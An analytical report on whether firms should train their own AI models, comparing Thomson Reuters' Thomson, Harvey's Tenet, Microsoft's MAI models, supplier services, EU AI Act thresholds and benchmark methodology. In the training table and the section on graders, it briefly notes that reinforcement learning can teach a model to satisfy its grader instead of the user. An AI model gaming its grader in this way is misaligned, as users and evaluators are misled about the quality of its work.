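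The neutrality score rose to 85.3% for Snowdon and 97.3% for the finished Thomson. Chen and colleagues emphasise that Snowdon's refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. But on adversarial tests, which try to provoke bad behaviour, the score dropped from 95.9% for Qwen3.5 to 78.8% for Snowdon, and recovered to 93.4% only after the later stages. A firm that edits a model's values should repeat its safety tests after every stage.

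The third stage was continued pre-training on the mixture of 200 billion tokens, which took about 12 days on 128 chips and used more than half of the final run's computing. Before starting it, the team ran short trials to find the best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

Chen and colleagues tried several gentle versions of this step, including LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each reduced forgetting, but the model learned correspondingly less about the company's subjects. After post-training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pre-training altogether. The team therefore trained hard and then blended the new weights with the old:

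final weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Chen and colleagues tested four learning rates, four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and values of α from 0.1 to 1. The best models came from intensive training followed by a blend that kept a smaller share of the new weights. Chen and colleagues call this result surprising, and gentle training might indeed be expected to have the same effect. A firm with a different base model would have to find its own value of α.

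The blended model knew more, but it still had to learn to use its knowledge. The team began with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Its penalty is

−log σ(β × (h₁ − h₂))

Here h₁ measures how much more likely the model has become to write the better answer since this stage began, and h₂ does the same for the worse answer. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between h₁ and h₂ counts. Because the penalty depends only on this gap, it can shrink while the model becomes less likely to write either answer. To prevent this, the team added a term that rewards imitating the better answer, weighted more heavily on tasks with one correct response. They left out a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it made the model forget too quickly.

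DPO ran in two rounds, one for general skills and one for research with tools, and took about 16 hours in total on 64 chips. Reinforcement learning then took more than eight days on up to 256 chips, 32 of which ran the AI judges. Its first round covered single steps, such as planning a search or summarising a document. In the second, the model carried out whole legal research tasks with the company's search tools and wrote a report with citations. It had up to an hour for each attempt.

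The judges broke each report into claims and checked them against the cited sources. A supported claim earned 1 point, a partly supported one 0.5, one without a citation 0.1, one with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and one contradicted by its source 0. In the first round for the smaller version of Thomson, the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. But the share contradicted by their sources ended almost where it began, so the model learned to cite sources more easily than it learned to stop misreading them.

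A judge can also give the same answer different scores on different occasions. Chen and colleagues had each candidate judge score a fixed set of answers several times, and discarded judges whose scores varied far more for the same answer than between different answers. Any firm that plans to use a model as a grader can easily run this check, but still needs a separate test of whether the model agrees with human experts.

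### Whether the deeper route is worth it

Thomson Reuters and Harvey improved their base models with very different methods, so neither case shows which depth of training is better. The DeepLearning.AI article *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* places Thomson Reuters' method between expensive pre-training and LoRA, which it describes as relatively limited. Tenet suggests that the limit depends on what the firm is teaching. LoRA limited Thomson Reuters' results when it tried to add knowledge, but it was enough for Harvey to change how a model carries out long assignments.

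Most firms would do well to try the lighter route, post-training alone, first and then look at the remaining mistakes. If the model searches badly, misses requirements or runs on too long, more reinforcement learning may help. If it misunderstands the firm's subject even when it has the right documents, the case for continued pre-training is stronger. A firm that goes straight to continued pre-training will still need post-training afterwards.

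### Training from scratch: Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft had a contractual reason to start late. According to Fortune (2025), its agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train. Those limits ended in late 2025, though OpenAI remains a partner, as Suleyman says in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

Microsoft AI gives three reasons for building MAI-Thinking-1 from the ground up. It believes a model should learn its abilities instead of copying another model's answers, because a model that copies is harder to steer and adapts badly to new situations. It wants to know where all the training data came from. It also wants to control the whole process, including a design that suits Microsoft's own chips, which Suleyman says have already brought a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency.

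The first reason does not require training from scratch. Thomson Reuters also avoided large-scale copying of another model's answers, even though it started from Qwen. The other two are stronger reasons to train from scratch, since an open-weight model's training data is largely undisclosed and its design is hard to change late in training. Chen and colleagues add that some traits from pre-training may survive everything a firm does afterwards, though they think this matters little for most organisations.

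Few other companies have these needs or Microsoft's budget. In *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Jonathan Schwarz, who leads AI research at Thomson Reuters, told Silverman that a billion dollars "might just" produce something competitive. A firm that starts from nothing also needs trillions of tokens of general text, because a model cannot learn everyday language, mathematics and code from a private archive alone, even a large one. The resulting model would also compete with open-weight models that are free to download.

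When the records are not text, training a modest model from scratch can be the cheaper choice, as for a bank or retailer using its own transactions. Nubank's own payment model beat the versions it built on open language models.

### Buying part of the process

A firm can also pay a supplier to provide the base model, the training software or the specialists. Suppliers divide the work and control with the firm in different ways, as three services illustrate.

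AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that gives customers versions of Amazon's Nova models from several stages of training and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's at each one. A firm can therefore add its knowledge before post-training, when the model has fewer skills to lose. It can also run reinforcement learning with its own graders. Reddit reports that its moderation model misses fewer threats and does work that Reddit used to divide among several models.

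The customer gets a private model but apparently cannot take it elsewhere. According to Info-Tech Research Group, the model runs only within the customer's account on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, and Amazon's documentation describes no way to export the weights. AWS charges an annual subscription but shows the price only to customers who log in. Okoone's *AWS introduces nova forge for tailored AI models* cites a CNBC report that prices start at $100,000 a year.

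Microsoft's Frontier Tuning applies reinforcement learning to a customer's own processes and data, within its compliance rules. The customer gets a tuned model and the skills and harness that go with it, according to Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026). The service began in June 2026 as a private preview that customers could use only with help from Microsoft's engineers.

In November Microsoft went further and offered to license the weights of its MAI models, but customers may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). Microsoft lists no price and refers buyers to their account teams. A partner with rare data may be able to negotiate ownership, since Suleyman says the Mayo Clinic will own the healthcare model it is developing with Microsoft.

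The success stories that suppliers publish need careful reading. Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* reports that a tuned model at Woven by Toyota, which develops software for automated driving, produced ready-to-use code fixes in 44% of the cases where fixes from leading models had needed human rework. The figure leaves out the fixes that the leading models got right, so readers cannot tell from it how the tuned model did on those.

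Mistral, a French AI company, puts fewer limits on where a model runs. Mistral says its Forge service covers pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning on a firm's internal data. On its product page, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, it promises that customers can choose where to deploy the resulting model without depending on one cloud company. VentureBeat reports that Mistral charges a licence fee, with optional fees for preparing data and for scientists who work inside the customer's company. Mistral does not charge for computing when customers train on their own chips.

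### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

A firm that trains another company's model deeply enough can be regulated as a developer itself. The EU's AI Act places duties on the *providers* of general-purpose models, the companies that put them on the market, including documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only in exceptional cases, when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

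CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the one-third figure is a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the firm has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential to cause large-scale harm. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that a firm that crosses the threshold is responsible only for its modification, so it would not have to document the original developer's work.

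The rule is harder to apply when the original model's developer has not disclosed how much computing it used. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a company cannot estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries systemic risk. Thomson's training took about 4.6 × 10²³ calculations, which is about 14 times the lower threshold but only a seventh of the higher one.

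Thomson Reuters might instead estimate how much computation Alibaba used. Chen and colleagues cite a rough formula in which training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use. Qwen3.5 uses about 17 billion weights per token, so Thomson would cross the one-third threshold only if Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues say that Thomson falls well short of 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU's stricter rules on systemic risk begin, but this does not settle whether Thomson Reuters counts as a provider under the ordinary rules.

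The threshold is based on the computing used in training, so a firm is not exempt just because it changes few weights. A cluster of 150 B200 chips running at a tenth of their top speed would pass the lower fallback threshold in under two weeks. Harvey used a similar number of newer chips for two months. Thomson's two rounds of DPO stayed far below the lower threshold, and most light tuning probably will too. A firm that sells in Europe should record its chips and training hours as it trains, and take legal advice before a long run.

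### Matching the training to the gap

The table sets each depth beside the kind of shortcoming it can fix.

| Depth | Gap it closes | What the firm needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tuning on examples, often with LoRA | The model uses the wrong format, style or categories on a narrow task | Good examples and modest computing | The target task improves and other abilities deteriorate |
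| Reinforcement learning on graded attempts | The model has the knowledge but works badly: it skips steps, misses requirements or wastes tokens | Realistic tasks, a reliable grader and enough chips for thousands of attempts | The model learns to satisfy the grader instead of the user |
| Continued pre-training, followed by post-training | The model lacks vocabulary or background that it needs at almost every step | A large archive with clear rights, general data to mix in, and a specialist team | The model forgets general skills, especially following instructions |
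| Training from scratch | No suitable base model exists, or the firm must control the design and all the data | For a general model, trillions of tokens and perhaps a billion dollars; far less for a small model of payments or clicks | The result is weaker than an open-weight model that the firm could have downloaded |

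## Testing the in-house model against the best outside model

Whether a firm should use a model it has trained depends on how that model compares with the ones it could rent. A firm can easily bias this comparison towards its own model by accident. For example, a team may spend months adjusting prompts and tools for its own model, then spend only an afternoon on the outside model and leave it on default settings.

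### Rules for a fair test

Splitting a firm's records at random can put closely related records in both the training and test sets. If an insurer trains on nine letters from a claim and tests on the tenth, the training data already contains most of the answer, so it is safer to hold out whole claims or everything after a certain date.

Public tests are a weaker substitute because their questions end up in the training data of later models, and because small differences mean little once the best models all score near the top. Chen and colleagues therefore built 20 tests of their own with more than 11,000 questions. Specialists wrote the questions and model answers from real documents, software screened them for obvious mistakes, and a senior reviewer checked the ones that remained. The team then froze each test under a version number and compared scores only within the same version, so that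 a change in score reflected a change in the model.

Every model should run in the same harness, with the same tools and documents. An agent's score depends on the model and the harness together, so a firm that changes both at once cannot tell which one helped. With the set-up fixed, each comparison measures something different:

| What the firm compares | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
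| The in-house model and its unmodified base | What the training added |
| The in-house model and the newest outside model at its highest effort setting | What the firm gains or loses by not renting the best |
| The in-house model and an outside model of similar cost | Whether renting something cheaper would do |
| One model with the firm's documents and the same model without them | What access to the documents adds, whoever owns the weights |

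Effort settings matter because a model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer or tries several times. Hron and Schwarz published early scores for Thomson in July in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (2026). LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) pointed out that Thomson had used test-time scaling, which uses extra computing on each answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode off. Hron replied that the extra computing had raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789, and that the slower GPT-5.5 runs had not finished in time.

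The effect on a single test can be much larger. In July, Thomson scored 35.2% on the hard legal questions of a test called PRBench, against 31.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In the later technical report, where it answered in a single pass, it scored 31.6%, which nearly erased its lead.

Fusion, Thomson's version of test-time scaling, has the model write three answers and combine them into a fourth. Chen and colleagues also tried it on the base model, Qwen3.5. Averaged over four groups of tests, Qwen3.5 scored about 65 in a single pass and 71.2 with Fusion, while Thomson scored 71.9 in a single pass and 73.9 with Fusion. On these tests, a firm could have got most of the benefit of training by using Fusion on the base model instead, paying for about four times as much output on every question. Chen and colleagues see this as an argument for training, because a firm pays for training once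 and for Fusion every time. That argument holds for a firm with enough questions to spread the training cost over.

The firm should record speed and cost per finished task alongside quality. Prices per token can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at a price per token 20% below that of Opus 5, but said typical work would cost about 40% less because the new model also needs fewer tokens. Franzen (2026) reported the release in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* four weeks after Thomson's launch, so a firm that tested against Opus 4.8 in August already had to test again.

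### Who marks the answers

Marking a legal memo, unlike marking a multiple-choice test, takes judgement. A firm with thousands of memos will probably have a model do most of the marking, but asking it for a single overall mark works badly. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between such marks and the judgements of four experienced lawyers, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together.

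Their own method splits the marking in two. The judge model lists the claims in an answer and checks each against an expert's model answer, which gives *precision*, the share of claims that hold up. Separately, it lists the points that the expert treated as essential and counts how many the answer covers, which gives *recall*. If 18 of an answer's 20 claims hold up and it covers 9 of 15 essential points, its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.6. The combined score gives recall more weight:

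F₂ = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.64. Scores given this way correlated with the lawyers' judgements at 0.78. The split also helps a team decide what to fix, since a model that invents things needs different training from one that leaves things out.

A model can learn its grader's mistakes, so a firm should not rely only on the grader used in training. A model should not grade its own answers either. In Thomson's safety tests, GLM-5.2 graded every model's answers, including its own, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. People should also compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

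### What training added to Thomson

The main results in Chen and colleagues' report follow most of these rules. Every model got identical prompts, and where a test allowed tools, every model got the same ones. The results also include the base model. Scores are percentages:

| Tests | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
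| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |

The legal result is the most convincing evidence that training worked. Thomson beat its base model in all ten groups of legal tests, by margins from 1.6 points on long research reports to 15.1 on Harvey's benchmark of legal assignments. It beat Opus 4.8 in six groups and lost in four, and their averages differed by 0.1 points, which is effectively a tie.

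The overall average makes the training look more effective than it was. Half of the 5.5-point gain over the base model comes from two of the 24 equally weighted groups of tests, political neutrality and long documents. Few firms would choose a model for its political neutrality, and without those two groups the gain is about 2.9 points.

The jump on long documents looks odd. Snowdon, the version of Qwen3.5 with only its values edited, already scored 74.6, and that edit should not teach a model to read long documents. The smaller version of the base model showed no such jump. Something may have gone wrong when the team ran the large base model on this test.

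Thomson's factuality score also fell, by 2.5 points. Factuality here covers recalling facts and noticing when supplied documents contradict each other or lack the answer. Thomson's robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3, while Opus 4.8 scored 78.2. The robustness tests include whether a model holds to the law when a user pushes it to rely on an overruled case. A law firm might care more about the drop in robustness than about a few points on a general average.

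The main table could have compared Thomson with tougher rivals. It leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both appear elsewhere in the same report. It does include GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. Without any training by Thomson Reuters, GLM-5.2 averaged 78.1 on the legal tests, only 0.3 points below Thomson. A firm should therefore also test its model against newer free models, which would help it judge whether its lead will last.

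### Better weights or better documents

Thomson Reuters asked its in-house model, Thomson, and leading outside models 53 legal research questions and checked whether the cited sources supported each claim. The company reports that Thomson scored 0.83 and two outside models scored 0.65 and 0.68. Kardos-Nyheim says his team cares most about this result.

But Thomson was searching Westlaw and Practical Law, two of the company's legal databases, while the outside models were searching the open web. LawNext objected that any model with Westlaw would probably beat any model without it. Because both the weights and the documents differed, the gap cannot show how much the weights contributed.

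The missing comparison exists. Hron told LawNext that when four models all had Thomson Reuters' content and the same simple harness, their overall scores ran from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89. At least one outside model therefore did better. Chen and colleagues report what seems to be the same test in more detail:

| Legal research, same tools | Citation accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
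| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 (base) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Given the same documents, the free base model cited slightly more accurately than Thomson. Training improved completeness, the share of necessary points that a report covers, but not citations. Chen and colleagues emphasise a rise in citation accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83, but they measure it from Snowdon, whose score had dropped after the edit to its values. The later training mostly restored accuracy to Qwen3.5's level. With only 53 questions, differences of two or three points may be chance.

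LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that a company briefing on this benchmark compared Thomson with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. If these were also the two models in the headline, access to the company's content raised their citation accuracy by about nine points on average, more than half of the gap to Thomson.

Accounts differ on how well Thomson performs on the open web. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that Andrew Bean, a scientist at the company, said Thomson was broadly competitive when every model had only the web, and equal or slightly better with the company's content. But *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* puts Thomson about 15 points behind both rivals on citation accuracy with open-web content. Bean may have been describing completeness and accuracy together. Neither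 account shows that Thomson's training gives it an advantage at citing ordinary web pages.

So for legal research, the company's advantage comes mostly from its databases, and it would keep that advantage if it connected them to a rented model, as it already does in CoCounsel. A customer could also get much of the benefit by licensing the databases and connecting them to a model of its choice. The trained weights seem to matter more for long assignments. On Harvey's benchmark, where every model works from the same client files, Thomson scored 85.7 and its base model scored 70.6.

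Any firm can separate the effect of its model from the effect of its documents by testing the in-house model and the best outside model, each with and without the documents. If the outside model catches up once it has the documents, the in-house model's advantage came from the documents, and the firm may not need its own model.

### What lawyers preferred

Thomson Reuters also had 35 attorney-editors compare its in-house model, Thomson, with five outside models, in a study by Chen and colleagues. The editors wrote 3,035 requests of the kind they would make at work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each request, they saw an answer from Thomson and one from an outside model, in random order and without the models' names, and said which they preferred.

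On legal requests, evaluators preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%, with the rest tied. The results were closer on general requests, where Thomson led GPT-5.6 Sol by 47% to 34% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 43% to 40%.

The editors also rated each answer separately. Thomson's answers scored about the same as its rivals' on legal soundness, from 1.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Its lead came from completeness (5 to 10 points higher) and usefulness (6 to 9 points higher).

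The study compares whole products, as Chen and colleagues say. Thomson had legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had web search, which Thomson lacked. But on legal questions, lawyers were evenly split between Thomson with and without its tools, so the databases can't explain all of the preference for Thomson. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a Westlaw citation strongly hints at which system wrote an answer. Attorney-editors, who write this kind of reference material for a living, may like thorough answers more than a partner in a hurry would.

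Few outsiders have tested Thomson so far. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran it on three of its tests. In a single pass, Thomson scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax and 39.0% on finance, and it scored higher with Fusion. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports tests by two academics, which Thomson Reuters quoted in its announcement. Jonathan Choi, who teaches tax law, found that Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude all answered his class questions correctly, but he preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI laboratories at Queen's and Cornell, found Thomson's citations generally competitive with those of leading models. Thomson Reuters says further academic testing is under way.

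### Tenet, and how the set-up changes a score

Harvey's benchmark contains more than 1,200 legal assignments, each with about 50 pass-or-fail criteria, and an assignment passes only if the work meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the held-out assignments, and its base model, Kimi K3, passed 10.8%. Thomson's score of 85.7 on the same benchmark is not comparable with these pass rates. It apparently measures the share of criteria met, since Kimi K3 scores 83.7 on that scale.

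When a memo must meet every criterion to pass, the pass rate is very sensitive to the judge. If a judge wrongly rejects one satisfied criterion in a hundred, at random, a perfect memo graded on 50 criteria will pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Two judges who agree on almost every criterion can therefore report quite different pass rates.

A fair comparison tests both models in the same set-up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the unmodified Kimi K3 a pass rate of 26.7%, but it runs the benchmark in its own harness with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Comparing that figure with Tenet's 19.7% would wrongly suggest that two months of training had made the model worse. Harvey's comparison comes close to using the same set-up. Harvey ran Tenet itself, in the public harness with one added tool, and took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI, which uses its own software and changed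 the judge's instructions to make marking cheaper. Vals says this makes no substantive difference, and Harvey finds that Vals's scores track its own closely, but some of the nine-point gap could still come from the set-up.

Another test in Harvey's report shows how much the harness can change a score. The recruiter Mercor runs a benchmark of professional assignments called APEX Agents. On its corporate-law tasks, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness and 67.5% in Harvey's. That 8.7-point difference is about as large as the whole gain that Harvey reports for Tenet on Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey's harness also raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%. Since Tenet ran in Harvey's harness, the fair comparison on this test is with its base model, Kimi K3, at 67.5%, though Harvey's main leaderboard uses Mercor's lower figure.

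Small tests are another source of doubt. On a version of the benchmark for contract work, Tenet passed 20% more tasks than its base, which sounds substantial. The test has 50 tasks and the pass rate rose by two percentage points, which amounts to one more task. A rough guide to the uncertainty in a pass rate p measured on n tasks is its standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a pass rate of 10% on 50 tasks, that is about 4 points, twice the size of the improvement.

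Harvey discloses these differences test by test. It also let Mercor run Tenet on 100 private legal tasks without revealing the tasks or the individual scores. This is a good way to do outside testing because the developer cannot train on questions it never sees. Tenet is probably better than Kimi K3 at long legal assignments, since it also improved on assignment tests that Harvey did not use in training. On PRBench's hard questions, which test legal reasoning without a folder of files, the gain from 36.0% to 36.8% was not statistically significant. The size of the improvement will stay uncertain until someone runs both models in the same harness with the same judge.

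### When slightly worse and much cheaper is good enough

Microsoft AI says that MAI Code 2, the coding model Microsoft released in November 2026, reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Microsoft ran four public coding tests in its own GitHub Copilot tool, averaged the results, and used a promotional price that is half the normal one.

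*微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data, gives average costs per task of $0.31 for MAI Code 2, $0.76 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.31 for Opus 5.5. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about $0.62 per task, which is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 but about four-fifths of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. MAI Code 2 looks better when compared with Opus 5.5, but a buyer who cares about price would probably not have chosen Opus 5.5 anyway.

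Whether a small loss of quality is worth the saving depends on what a failure costs. The cheaper model is the better choice when

saving per task > extra failures per task × cost of one failure

If Opus 5.5 completes 70 of 100 coding tasks, MAI Code 2, at 96% of that rate, completes about 67. A firm using MAI Code 2 then gets 2.8 more failures per 100 tasks but saves about $600, so it comes out ahead unless each extra failure costs more than about $214 to find and fix, or roughly two hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. If GPT-6.1 Sol also completes 70, MAI Code 2, at 98% of that rate, has 1.4 more failures and saves $45, so the break-even cost drops to about $32 per extra failure, or 20 minutes. At MAI Code 2's full price, it is about $10, or six minutes.

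The calculation only works if someone notices the failures. Routine code suits a cheaper model because automatic checks catch many mistakes before they do harm. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes the two as models for everyday business coding, and recommends the smaller one for explanations, small edits and routine fixes. A false citation in a court filing may go unnoticed until the other side finds it, and it can cost far more than the model saved. For such work, a firm should pay for the best model it can get, whether that model is its own or another company's.

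A cheap model may match or beat expensive ones on a narrow enough task. Harvey and Applied Compute, a company that helps firms train models, post-trained GLM-5.2 to fill in large tables of facts drawn from up to 10,000 documents. Harvey reports that the model beat the strongest rivals by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey trained it inside the software that customers use for this job. The rivals were not trained there, so part of the lead may come from that difference, but it still benefits customers who will use the model only in that software.

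## Keeping pace as outside models improve

A test compares an in-house model only with the outside models available at the time. Outside labs release stronger models every few months, while the firm's own model stays the same. The strongest case against building is that the labs spend more on training than almost any customer can, firms that rent their models get the improvements with no effort, and a specialized model may lose its lead before it has repaid the cost of training. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, calls this the "improvement pace" and considers it insurmountable for an institution that tunes its own model for general-purpose reasoning.

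### Three specialists that general models overtook

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg published *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper about a model of the same name, with about 50 billion weights, that it had trained from scratch. According to *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, training took 650,000 chip-hours and cost about $2.67 million, and the model could quickly go out of date because financial markets change fast.

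OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the July version of GPT-4 with BloombergGPT's published scores and with small models each trained for a single task. The figures below are percentages. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1 scores, which weigh precision and recall equally.

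| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging sentiment in financial news and microblogs | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about company figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

Within four months of its publication, BloombergGPT was behind GPT-4 on most of the tasks tested. It beat GPT-4 only at finding names, on a test with 98 examples, and even there an older kind of statistical model beat both after training on similar documents. The cheap single-task models did better against GPT-4, beating it by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names and nearly matching it on sentiment.

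In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 held the records on exam questions, thanks to expensive tuning on medical material. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) beat those records with GPT-4 without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, uses software to find the solved practice questions most similar to each new question and add them to the prompt as examples, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 then answers several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer.

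GPT-4 with Medprompt set new records on all nine public test sets. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, with about a tenth as many model calls. Nori and colleagues held out a random fifth of each test set until the end and got about the same scores on it, so they had probably not just fitted their prompts to the tests. Medprompt needs a stock of solved questions, but a firm could use its settled claims in the same way with a rented model, so having good examples is not by itself a reason for a firm to train its own model.

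OpenAI's general model o3 outperformed a specialized programming model that the company had built from an earlier general model, o1. To make the specialized model, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and added software for choosing among its answers. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and made up to 50 submissions. It scored 213 points. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on the experiment, reports that o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with a much simpler selection method. The gold-medal threshold was about 360.

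On CodeForces, a programming contest website, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807 and the selection software then raised it to 2214, so three-quarters of the specialist's gain over o1 came from the software around the model. o3 reached 2724.

### Whether the pattern holds for private work

In each case, a specialized model that was not updated was compared with a general model that was newer or probably larger, mostly on public tasks. Labs train on exam questions, headlines and contest problems anyway. They don't train on C3 AI's Type System or a law firm's reasons for turning down a deal, and their next release won't include these either. But outside models are also getting better at using documents a firm gives them, which can reduce a lead based on private knowledge.

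Several studies from 2026 offer evidence against building. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on work in education, including two that their developers had post-trained for teaching. These two scored lowest overall, at 76.4 and 77.0, while the top six scored 83.1 to 83.7. They ranked in the middle on practical teaching, a module of only 45 tasks, and last on educational judgement. Jiang and colleagues report that general models matched or passed them through ordinary updates within months of the specialised models' release. The study does not compare the specialised models with their own base models, so post-training may have improved them, but not enough to keep up with general models.

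Jiang and colleagues think specialisation lasts longest where answers are easy to check, as in competition mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis, because training then has a clear target. But as the fate of o1-ioi suggests, the labs can train on these tasks too when they are public. A firm probably has better prospects where the checks are both easy and private, such as whether a program runs on its own platform.

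The medical evidence is mixed. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and found that medical tuning almost always improved models over their bases. Yet the top five on the automatically scored tests were all general models from outside labs, and the best specialist, Baichuan M3, came eighth, just behind an untuned Qwen3 of the same size. *Medmarks* left out older medical models because both they and their bases were badly out of date. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models, general models also came out ahead, though the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. Specialisation may therefore still be worthwhile for a firm that needs a small model.

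MedGemma is Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma, so comparing the two shows what tuning added. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical reviews. AI judges preferred MedGemma to Gemma when both had to rely on what they learned in training, but the difference was no longer significant when both were given the relevant studies. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds, and neither version of MedGemma beat the untuned Gemma 3. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, well ahead of the medical models.

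By contrast, in a large study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians who did not know which system had written each answer rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness and sourcing. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. An earlier study, which used questions from a corporate version of ChatGPT, found that general tools did better. Both studies compared whole products, so neither shows what the model weights contributed, but together they show how much a firm's test results depend on whose questions it uses.

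These studies each measure one point in time, while Harvey's record comes closer to following one specialist over time. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2024) reported in August 2024 that the company's own models produced 74% of what an expert lawyer's finished work would contain, compared with about 60% for the leading public models. That lead lasted less than nine months. By May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven outside models had passed its original system, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google. By February 2026, the best outside models had reached 90%, according to *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2026).

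In June 2026, Harvey (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 13.3% on its harder benchmark of complete legal assignments. Harvey's new model, Tenet, later scored 19.7%, though the two runs may have used different set-ups. A specialist can retake the lead by building on a newer base model, but there is no reason to expect the second lead to be permanent either.

### Rebuilding on each new base

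Firms that build their own models expect each one to go out of date, and keep the data, tests and training software to use on the next base. Lorica calls this collection a "model factory" and thinks it matters more than any model it produces. Kardos-Nyheim says Thomson Reuters has changed the base of its model, Thomson, "many times" in recent years and will keep doing so as open-weight models improve. C3 AI has rebuilt Narwhal through five generations of open models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, chose Kimi K2.5 as its base after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code.

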